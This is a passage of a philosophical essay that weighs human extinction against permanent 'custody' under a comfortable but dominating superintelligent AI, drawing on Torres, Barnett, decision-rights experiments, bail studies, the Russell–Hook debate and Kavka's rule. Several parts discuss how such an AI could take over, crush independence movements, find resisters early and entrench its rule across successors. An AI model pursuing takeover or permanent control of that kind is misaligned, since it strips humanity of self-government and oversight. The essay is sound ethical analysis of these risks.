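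A woman born into custody would have a comfortable life with some ordinary pain. If domination is only the absence of a good, her life is worth 90 points on Draper's view by the standards that apply if she exists. By the standards that apply if she never exists, her comfort has no value but her pain is still bad, so never existing is better. Custody and extinction are then incomparable as far as her well-being goes. If domination is an evil of 100 points, her life is worth −10 even counting her comfort, so extinction is better by both sets of standards. The 90-point threshold therefore still matters, but when domination is a smaller evil than that, custody is incomparable with extinction instead of better. Draper also thinks there are impersonal reasons to prefer a world that contains happy lives, which could make custody better than extinction.

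### Well-being, agency and freedom first

On a desire theory of well-being, whether domination is an evil or the absence of a good may depend on the attitudes of the people living under it. Mathison argues that evils on such a theory should come from aversions, the negative counterparts of desires, and not from frustrated desires. On this view, someone who wants to help govern the world but cannot misses a good, while someone who hates having a master suffers an evil. Many of the people who lived through an AI takeover might hate being ruled, but their descendants might have neither that aversion nor the desire to govern, so the loss could begin as an evil and eventually disappear.

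Mathison also argues that pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. If domination resembles pain in this way, counting it as an evil rather than a missing good might change its size as well as its sign. A loss of 100 points might become a loss of 150, which would put custody at −60 and free survival 130 points above it.

If domination only reduces the value of comfort by some proportion, it works like a missing good when the alternative is extinction, because the reduction cannot make a life's value negative.

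Agency also fits the missing-good reading, which is why the calculation for self-government added points to free lives. An empty planet has no self-government either, so the lack of it does not by itself make custody worse than extinction. Thwarted agency may be different, because an AI that breaks up an independence movement stops its members from reaching a goal they set themselves. If this lowers each member's score by 100 points and one person in a hundred joins, the average life in custody falls from 90 to 89. The average would fall below zero only if more than 90 per cent of people tried and failed.

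The two rules that put freedom first differ in the same way. Minimising dominated lives treats domination as an evil and ranks extinction above custody, while maximising free lives treats freedom as a good. But minimising dominated lives also ranks extinction above futures that hardly anyone would call custody. If each generation had 8 billion people and only one of them had a master, extinction would still rank higher because it contains no dominated lives.

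Subtracting dominated lives from free ones avoids this result while still treating domination as an evil. The future with one dominated person scores 7,999,999,998 per generation, extinction scores 0 and custody scores −8 billion. Someone who puts freedom first can therefore rank extinction above custody without preferring an empty world to one that is almost entirely free.

### The zero given to extinction

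All these comparisons give extinction a value of zero, which not everyone accepts. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or die early. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction can be bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think that this absence is better than humanity's continued existence, though most of them condemn killing people to bring it about.

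Torres illustrates the disagreement with a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so humanity dies out without violence over 120 years. An equivalence theorist has no objection if people chose freely, a further-loss theorist considers it a colossal tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still considers a violent extinction horrendous because of what it would do to more than 8 billion people.

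Adding up comfort in every generation assumes a further-loss view, because it counts the comfort of people who would never exist if the AI killed everyone. If only people already alive count, much less is at stake. Suppose they have half their lives left on average, so each has half the usual points to gain or lose. The table compares their totals with the totals when 100 later generations also count.

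| Whose lives count | Reading | C − E | F − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at the takeover | Domination is an evil | −40 billion | 320 billion |
| People alive at the takeover | Freedom is a missing good | 360 billion | 320 billion |
| Those people and 100 later generations | Domination is an evil | −8,040 billion | 64,320 billion |
| Those people and 100 later generations | Freedom is a missing good | 72,360 billion | 64,320 billion |

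These figures leave out the suffering that the AI causes when it kills people. If that suffering counts as −10 points per person, extinction is worth −80 billion. Custody is then 40 billion points better than extinction for people already alive, even if domination is an evil. If 100 later generations also count, custody is still 7,960 billion points worse. The violence of the takeover can therefore decide the ranking on an equivalence view, but it hardly matters if the future is long.

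Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another 10 million years. Their comfort, at 90 points each, is worth 125,000 times the 360 billion at stake for the living, but if their lives are worth −10 each, custody is far worse than extinction. A further-loss theorist therefore has the most reason to settle whether domination is an evil.

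Someone might instead accept that people have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones, and apply the same asymmetry to outcomes. She would count later lives against custody if they were worth less than zero, and ignore them otherwise. With 100 later generations, C − E is 360 billion if domination is the absence of a good and −8,040 billion if it is an evil.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them. As a contractualist, she holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that only the pain, deaths and trauma count. According to Torres, her view is that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effect on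 the interests of people now alive.

Her view concerns wrongness and does not rank outcomes. Under it, people born into custody could object to a principle that allowed an AI to rule them, unlike people whom extinction prevents from existing. But contractualists usually compare individual objections without adding them up, and a person whom the AI kills has a stronger objection than one who lives in comfort without freedom. On that comparison, killing everyone is the greater wrong, however many generations live in custody.

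Further-loss theorists also count losses other than well-being. Torres mentions art, science, unfinished projects and the memory of the dead, who the philosopher Günther Anders thought would die a "second death" if nobody remained to remember them. Custody could preserve most of these. If they are worth 100 billion points per generation, custody ranks 20 billion points above extinction even when domination lowers each life to −10. The AI would then be keeping culture going through people for whom it would have been better never to have lived. Anyone who finds this unacceptable should deny that cultural goods can make up for lives that are bad for the people who live them.

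Pro-extinctionists would rank both custody and free survival below an empty world, but some of their reasons apply less to custody. A comfortable custody would remove most poverty, violence and disease, and a custodian could stop people from harming other species. Neither difference would sway those who believe that life is inherently bad. Torres quotes Simon Knutsson, who would not call an empty world good but thinks it "the best possible world", which means that no outcome can have a value above zero.

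### The value of an AI civilisation

An AI takeover would not leave the world empty if the AI systems survived. Barnett, who considered a future of well-treated but relatively poor humans acceptable, argues that AI therefore differs from an asteroid that could destroy civilisation, because AI systems might go on to build a civilisation of their own with great moral value. He concludes that the usual case for delaying AI, which appeals to the value of the long-term future, rests on an unstated preference for the human species. He still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

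Some definitions of humanity would include the AI systems. Torres points out that Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with comparable moral status. On such a definition, an AI that killed every member of *Homo sapiens* might not have caused human extinction. It is clearer to reserve the word "human" for the people whose survival is in question, and to count the value of the AI systems separately.

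Suppose an AI civilisation is worth 10,000 billion points per generation, whether or not the AI keeps humans alive. If domination is the absence of a good, extinction is worth 10,000 billion and custody 10,720 billion, so custody is still worth 720 billion more. If domination is an evil, custody is still worth 80 billion less than extinction. The comparison doesn't depend on whether AI systems would be conscious, because the value of their civilisation is the same in both outcomes.

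The AI civilisation's value cancels from the comparison with free survival only if free survival includes an equally valuable AI civilisation. Without one, free survival is worth 1,360 billion if freedom is a missing good, and custody leads by 9,360 billion. With one, free survival leads by 640 billion, as before. Critics of Barnett reply that AI systems may have no moral value, or may not care about the things that make a civilisation worth having. He answers that an AI civilisation could also turn out to be much better than a human one. This uncertainty affects whether people should risk a takeover much more than whether they should hope to survive one.

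A valuable AI civilisation also changes what counts as an existential catastrophe. If all three outcomes include an AI civilisation worth 10,000 billion, extinction has 88 per cent of the value of free survival. Under Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe leaves only a small fraction of the possible value, so killing every human would not be one, even though the differences in value between the outcomes are the same as they were without the AI civilisation.

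The AI civilisation's value drops out of the comparison between custody and extinction only if that civilisation is equally good in both. Humans in custody would use land and energy that the AI systems could have used for themselves. If this reduced the AI civilisation's value by a tenth, or 1,000 billion points, extinction would come out 280 billion points ahead even if domination were only the absence of a good. One planet's resources would be a much smaller share of the total for an AI that had spread across many star systems. An AI that keeps people comfortable probably has different aims from one that kills them. If it cares about the welfare of other minds, it may build a better civilisation for its own kind, which would be a further reason to prefer custody.

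## What choices between freedom, comfort and survival show

When people have to choose between freedom and money, or between freedom and safety, what they give up is some evidence of how much they value each. This evidence is useful because we can't work out from a definition whether a person loses 30 points or 100 by having a master. People's choices may also show whether they trade freedom for other goods at all. Someone who puts every bit of freedom before comfort should refuse to give up any control for any amount of money.

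### Paying to keep control of a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to separate the value of making a decision from the value of its results. In their laboratory experiment, one player held the right to make decisions about a project that might succeed or fail, and she could pass that right to a second player. She stated the minimum effort she would require from the second player before handing over the decision. Her answer implied that she was indifferent, at that level of effort, between deciding herself and letting the other player decide.

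Keeping control and giving it up each amounted to a lottery with its own chances and payoffs. The experimenters later offered the players the same lotteries with no decision attached, and found the guaranteed payment that each player valued as much as each lottery. If people care about decisions only for their results, the two payments should be equal. On average, the payment was about 17 per cent higher for the lottery that had come with giving up control, which means players had been demanding better prospects to make up for losing the decision itself.

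Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to measure how much money people would give up to keep control. Participants chose between an asset that paid out only if they answered a question correctly and one that paid out only if a partner answered a different question correctly. They also estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Going by those estimates, people who wanted only money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions, but participants did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the assets to keep control.

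The estimates matter because people tend to overrate themselves. In a 2012 draft of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20 per cent more likely to choose control than people with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have been. Overconfidence explained part of that gap, but 34 per cent of it could be explained only by a preference for control. An experiment that recorded only the bets would have greatly overstated how much participants valued control.

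If people applied the same premiums to their whole lives, they would choose custody over free survival. Choosing free survival would lower their comfort score from 90 to 70, a loss of 22 per cent. The quiz players gave up at most 15 per cent on average, and a 17 per cent premium for losing control is equivalent to sacrificing about 14 per cent to keep it. But nobody knows whether these percentages hold when the stakes rise. A person might give up a larger share of her comfort to control her whole life than to control a single bet. Or she might give up a smaller share, because losing 14 per cent of her health matters more to her than losing 14 per cent of a few dollars.

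The results count against giving strict priority to every kind of control, since people would give up control of a decision for a good enough offer. They are compatible with the view that only basic liberties have priority, because control of a quiz bet is not a basic liberty.

Neither experiment put anyone under a master. The quiz partner only answered a question and had no power over the participant, so a participant who bet on the partner depended on the partner's knowledge, not the partner's will. In the experiment with projects, the second player could gain real power over the first player's earnings, but only if the first player granted it. That power covered one small payment, and the experimenters enforced the rules. Keeping the decision also gave the first player power over the second player's earnings, so the premium may include a taste for power over others.

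*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* mentions two findings that bear more directly on AI rule. Neri and Rommeswinkel found in 2014 that people prefer others not to affect their payoffs, which is closer to an objection to having a master than to a wish to make decisions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2016 that people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict much better than they do, unless they can affect the result slightly. If that is enough to satisfy people, a custodian could let them adjust details while it kept all its power. They would then have what they wanted without being any freer.

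Premiums for individual control are also a poor guide to the value of collective self-government. When experimenters gave decision rights to teams, those that made decisions smoothly valued the rights much less than individuals did, and the value was often not measurably above zero. Teams that fought over their decisions valued the rights very highly. Multiplying one person's premium by 8 billion would be a bad way to estimate what self-rule is worth to humanity.

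### Paying to stay out of jail

Bail offers defendants a more serious trade, since they can pay to be free until trial. Abrams and Rohlfs (2011), in *Optimal bail and the value of freedom*, used an experiment run in Philadelphia in 1981 and 1982. According to the data description in *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, researchers randomly assigned eight of the city's Municipal Court judges to use draft guidelines for setting bail and eight to decide without them. The random assignment helps separate the effect of the price of release from other differences between defendants. Abrams and Rohlfs estimate that the typical defendant in their sample would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom.

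That is about $11 a day, or some $325,000 over a life of 80 years. The figure is a poor measure of what a free life is worth, because the calculated optimal bail levels are imprecise and willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. A defendant who has $1,000 and needs it for rent may pay less than a rich one to avoid the same suffering. Researchers make this point in Inquest, a magazine about incarceration. They prefer to ask people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, a comparison that doesn't involve money.

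Two of those researchers used the method in a survey. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) conclude that even short periods in jail do grave harm, and that detention is justified only if a person poses an extremely high risk of serious crime. This suggests that the figure of $11 a day reflects defendants' lack of money more than how little they suffer in jail.

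Both methods put a price on confinement, which involves several losses at once. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) counts lost earnings and the mental harm of physical incapacitation as part of the loss of freedom. Jail also separates people from their families and exposes them to violence. All these losses reduce comfort as the numerical example defines it. Someone who would pay a lot to leave jail might therefore pay nothing to escape a custodian that let her work, travel and live with her children.

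Confinement and domination can each exist without the other. If a court jails someone under laws that citizens control, and she can appeal to a judge who may overrule it, the state interferes with her severely but does not have unchecked power over her. A custodian that leaves people alone has unchecked power over them but does not interfere. The bail studies therefore measure the harm of confinement, which is mostly absent under a custodian, and provide little evidence about the harm of domination.

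### What a choice is evidence of

Even if we knew exactly how much people would give up for freedom from domination, we would still have to decide how to count it. On a desire theory of well-being, what someone would give up to have no master is fairly direct evidence of how much having one harms her. On an objective-list theory, it is evidence only to the extent that she is a good judge of her own good. People also pay for things that do not benefit them, such as clean rivers they will never visit. So someone who gives up comfort for self-government may regard self-government as good for her or as good in itself, and she could give up the same amount for either reason.

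How much comfort people would accept in exchange for their freedom has even less bearing on their right to be free from domination. Being willing to accept a master for 40 extra points of comfort is not the same as consenting to one.

The people who make these choices also live in societies where no AI rules them. They may overrate freedom because they were taught to prize it, or underrate it because they have never had to live without it. Asking people raised in custody would not solve the problem, because they might have adapted to custody. If both groups would give up a lot for freedom, that would be better evidence than either group's answer alone.

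### Russell and Hook on war and surrender

Researchers cannot give anyone a real choice between domination and human extinction. The closest historical argument took place during the Cold War. Some people feared that resisting the Soviet Union would lead to a nuclear war that nobody would survive, while others feared that refusing to risk such a war would put the world under Communist rule.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell and Philip Toynbee expected nuclear disarmament to bring Communist domination and thought that preferable to the prospect of nuclear war, according to a *Time* report quoted in a hostile article in Christianity Today (1958). Russell had no sympathy for Communist rule, but he thought that people could survive it and that later generations might see it soften or collapse, as other empires had, whereas extinction would be final.

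The American philosopher Sidney Hook argued against Bertrand Russell in the *New Leader*, a political magazine, in the spring and summer of 1958. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004) lists two articles from the July issue, Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Hook thought that a country that announced it would rather surrender than fight would invite the threats it feared, and that a country prepared to fight would probably not have to do either. He also denied that survival justified doing anything at all, arguing that someone who will do anything to stay alive will betray anyone.

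Hook mostly refused to accept that extinction and domination were the only options, so he and Russell were not simply ranking the two in opposite orders. Later in the debate, Hook (1962) called the idea that the West could only fight a nuclear war or surrender "patently absurd". The balance of terror was already a third possibility, and he thought it might last until both sides disarmed under controls. He also warned that surrender might not make the West safe, and that the West could end up "both Red and Dead".

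Hook also did not accept that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict the destruction of all life and civilisation, and said that submitting to tyranny sometimes does as much harm as defending freedom. Someone who expects many people to survive a war can be willing to fight it without preferring an empty world to a dominated one. Hook's position is therefore weak evidence for ranking extinction above custody. Russell's position is better evidence for the opposite ranking, because he accepted domination even though he expected it to be cruel. The lack of cruelty would have made a comfortable custody easier for him to accept, though its permanence would not.

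Other writers of the time also objected to reducing the matter to two options. *Quick and the Dead* (1958), an editorial in the journal *Worldview*, denied that civilisation faced a simple choice between war and surrender. *Liberty or Death*, a response in the same journal to the diplomat George Kennan, complained that moral choice becomes easy once someone leaves out politics and its consequences. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ranks extinction against survival under AI rule and moves straight to deciding what an AI laboratory should do. It is less damaging to the ranking itself, because anyone weighing the risks of two policies still needs to know how bad each result would be.

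A person who prefers death to slavery, as in the slogan "liberty or death", has not ranked human extinction above domination. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), distinguishes between risking one's own life for freedom and risking the existence of the human species. A rebel who dies fighting usually hopes that others will live in freedom afterwards, which is impossible if everyone dies with her. Her willingness to die may show that she values other people's freedom more than her own life. That is a reason to rank free survival very highly, but not a reason to rank extinction above survival under AI rule.

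### Jaspers on life worth living

In a book on the atomic bomb, published in German in 1958 and in English as *The Future of Mankind*, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers treated the bomb and totalitarian rule as the two great threats to humanity. He thought they were comparable because the bomb could end life and total rule could end the kind of life that is worth living. He did not think that survival should always come first, and he allowed that people might have to risk everything for freedom.

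Taken literally, Jaspers's description implies that permanent total rule would be no better than extinction, because a life not worth living has a value of zero or less. But the regimes he had in mind used terror, enforced lies, and made people inform on their neighbours. Comfortable custody need not involve any of this, so someone who agreed with Jaspers about Stalin's Russia could still rate a life in custody highly. To apply his judgement to custody, she would have to believe that the loss of freedom alone made lives under those regimes not worth living, and that terror was only the means of taking freedom away.

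Jaspers also doubted that anyone could settle the question in advance by calculation. Nobody in 1958 knew how likely a war was, what it would leave behind or how long a world dictatorship would last. He thought responsible people would have to decide when they faced the choice, and he hoped that a change in how people thought and lived would prevent both disasters. His view doesn't rank the two disasters, which is hard to accept for anyone who must choose between policies now, since every policy carries some risk of each.

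### How much depended on tyranny ending

Russell's case relied on the difference between a disaster that can end and one that cannot. Suppose in the example that domination is an evil of 100 points, so that a life in custody is worth −10. If AI rule lasts for ten generations and 100 free generations follow, the total is 55,200 billion points. If it lasts for all 110 generations, the total is −8,800 billion. Someone who thinks that dominated lives are worse than nothing should therefore still prefer domination to extinction if she gives freedom at least a 14 per cent chance of returning after ten generations.

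Reversibility also matters to people who think dominated lives are worth living. If agency adds 210 points to each free life and nothing to lives in custody, permanent custody keeps about 32 per cent of the value of free survival. Custody that lasts ten generations and is followed by 100 free ones keeps about 94 per cent. Russell could therefore value freedom very highly and still think surrender much better than annihilation.

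Hook saw that the argument depended on this and gave three reasons to doubt that people could overthrow a worldwide Communist dictatorship as they had hoped to overthrow Hitler. People resisting Hitler could look to countries that were still free or hostile to him. A Communist dictatorship would set up its own false underground to destroy the real one. And a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could demand that a community hand over its rebels or be annihilated. People who had disarmed because they could not bear the risk of war would then have the same reason to give in.

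The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war, after decades of competing with richer and freer countries. It never ruled the world or held the only nuclear weapons, so its fall shows only that a tyranny with powerful rivals can end. This gives Russell limited support against Hook, whose reasons concerned a tyranny with no such rivals.

All three reasons apply more strongly to a superintelligent custodian. It would leave no free country, it might identify likely resisters before they had met one another, and it would not need nuclear weapons to make a threat convincing. A human dictatorship also has weaknesses that an AI may lack. Its leaders grow old and quarrel over the succession, its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and its officials may stop believing in it. An AI that did not need human soldiers or officials, and copied its aims into every successor, could avoid these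 weaknesses.

Custody is permanent by definition, so Russell's argument gives no reason to prefer it to extinction. Anyone who ranks custody above extinction needs a reason to think that life under the AI is good enough even if freedom never returns. On most ways of counting freedom, comfort is such a reason. But if domination is bad enough to give each life negative value, the only reason to prefer survival would be the hope of a free future, which custody rules out.

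In an actual AI takeover, nobody could be certain that the AI's rule was permanent. The AI might fail, split into factions or decide to give power back. A person choosing between policies should therefore consider both permanent and temporary AI rule, weighting each by how likely it is. She may undervalue survival if she assumes permanence because an example does, or overvalue it if she infers from the end of every human empire that the AI's rule will end too.

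### Kavka's rule for two disasters

Hook and Russell disagreed partly because each policy made a different disaster more likely. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for such cases in "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980). It is for people who cannot put reliable numbers on how likely or how bad the disasters are, but know which is more likely and which is worse. Kavka argues that, under certain conditions, they should choose the option with the lowest overall chance of disaster.

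In Kavka's main example, a country can keep its nuclear weapons and run some risk of war, or give them up unilaterally and run a larger risk of Soviet domination. Maximin, a cautious rule for choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, favours giving up the weapons because war is worse than domination. Kavka's rule favours keeping them because war is less likely if the country keeps them than domination is if it gives them up.

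One of his conditions is that the two disasters must be about equally bad compared with escaping both. Without this condition, the rule would lead to absurd choices, such as accepting a 5 per cent chance of death to avoid a 6 per cent chance of a broken leg. Whether the rule applies to AI therefore depends on how freedom counts when extinction is compared with survival under AI rule.

Suppose one policy risks custody, another risks extinction, and each otherwise leads to free survival. Let F, C and E be the values of free survival, custody and extinction. The policy that risks custody has the higher expected value if its risk multiplied by F − C is smaller than the other policy's risk multiplied by F − E. The largest risk of custody worth accepting to avoid a 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore (F − E)/(F − C) per cent.

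| How freedom counts | F − C per life | F − E per life | Risk of custody worth accepting to avoid a 1 per cent risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | −20 | 70 | Any |
| Domination deducts 30 points | 10 | 70 | Up to 7 per cent |
| Domination halves comfort | 25 | 70 | Up to 2.8 per cent |
| Agency adds 210 points | 190 | 280 | Up to about 1.5 per cent |
| Domination is an evil of 100 points | 80 | 70 | Up to about 0.9 per cent |

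Kavka's rule would put every figure in the last column at 1 per cent. That is exactly right for someone whose first aim is as many free lives as possible, because custody and extinction are equal by that measure. It is close to right for someone who values agency highly, but badly wrong for someone who deducts 30 points.

AI rule is closer to extinction in badness if it is permanent. If agency is worth 210 points and AI rule ends after ten generations out of 110, people should accept a 16 per cent risk of AI rule to avoid a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If AI rule is permanent, they should accept only a 1.5 per cent risk, as the table shows. Kavka's rule therefore suits permanent AI rule better than it suited a Soviet empire that might have fallen.

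Suppose a laboratory could install a custodian to stop a dangerous rival. Installing it makes custody certain, while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction and an 80 per cent chance of free survival. Maximin favours the custodian and Kavka's rule favours holding back. With a deduction of 30 points, custody is worth 60 per life and holding back 56, so a laboratory that goes by expected value should install the custodian. With agency worth 210 points, custody is worth 90 and holding back 224, so it should hold back. Arguing about which rule is more cautious would not settle the choice, because each protects against a different loss.

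### Asking people to rank futures under AI

Surveys could ask about these outcomes directly, but what the answers meant would depend largely on the wording. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes several futures with superintelligence that differ in more than who holds power. In one, a "protector god" AI preserves people's sense of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In another, a "zookeeper" AI keeps alive some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Both AIs have unchecked power over people. Someone who preferred the protector god might care only about how people feel, so researchers could not tell from her answer whether she minded having a master.

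A better question would describe two futures with the same health, wealth, company and everyday choices, but people could overrule or replace the AI only in the first. Respondents could then say how much less comfortable the first future would have to be before they preferred the second. If slightly less comfort were enough, they would be giving freedom from domination little weight.

Comparing custody with extinction requires another question, which could use a standard method from decision theory. Respondents would choose between certain custody and a gamble between free survival and extinction. The surveyor would vary the chance of extinction until the respondent had no preference between the two options. If the respondent had no preference at a 14 per cent chance of extinction, custody would be about 86 per cent of the way from extinction to free survival, which matches a deduction of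 30 points. At a 68 per cent chance, custody would be 32 per cent of the way, which matches an agency value of 210. Anyone who refused the gamble even when free survival was certain would be ranking custody first.

The answers would still need careful interpretation. Many respondents will not believe that an AI will be kind forever, even when asked to assume it, and will rate custody lower because they fear what the AI might do. Words such as "pet" and "guardian" would push their answers in opposite directions. When asked about extinction, some would imagine their own deaths and others the end of human history. People who seek out a poll on a website about AI risk may also have unusual views, so a random sample of the public would better reflect common opinion.

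Stevenson and Mayson asked about harms that some people can compare from experience, having been both jailed and robbed. A survey comparing extinction with AI rule could not draw on such experience, because nobody has lived under a superintelligence and nobody could report on being extinct.
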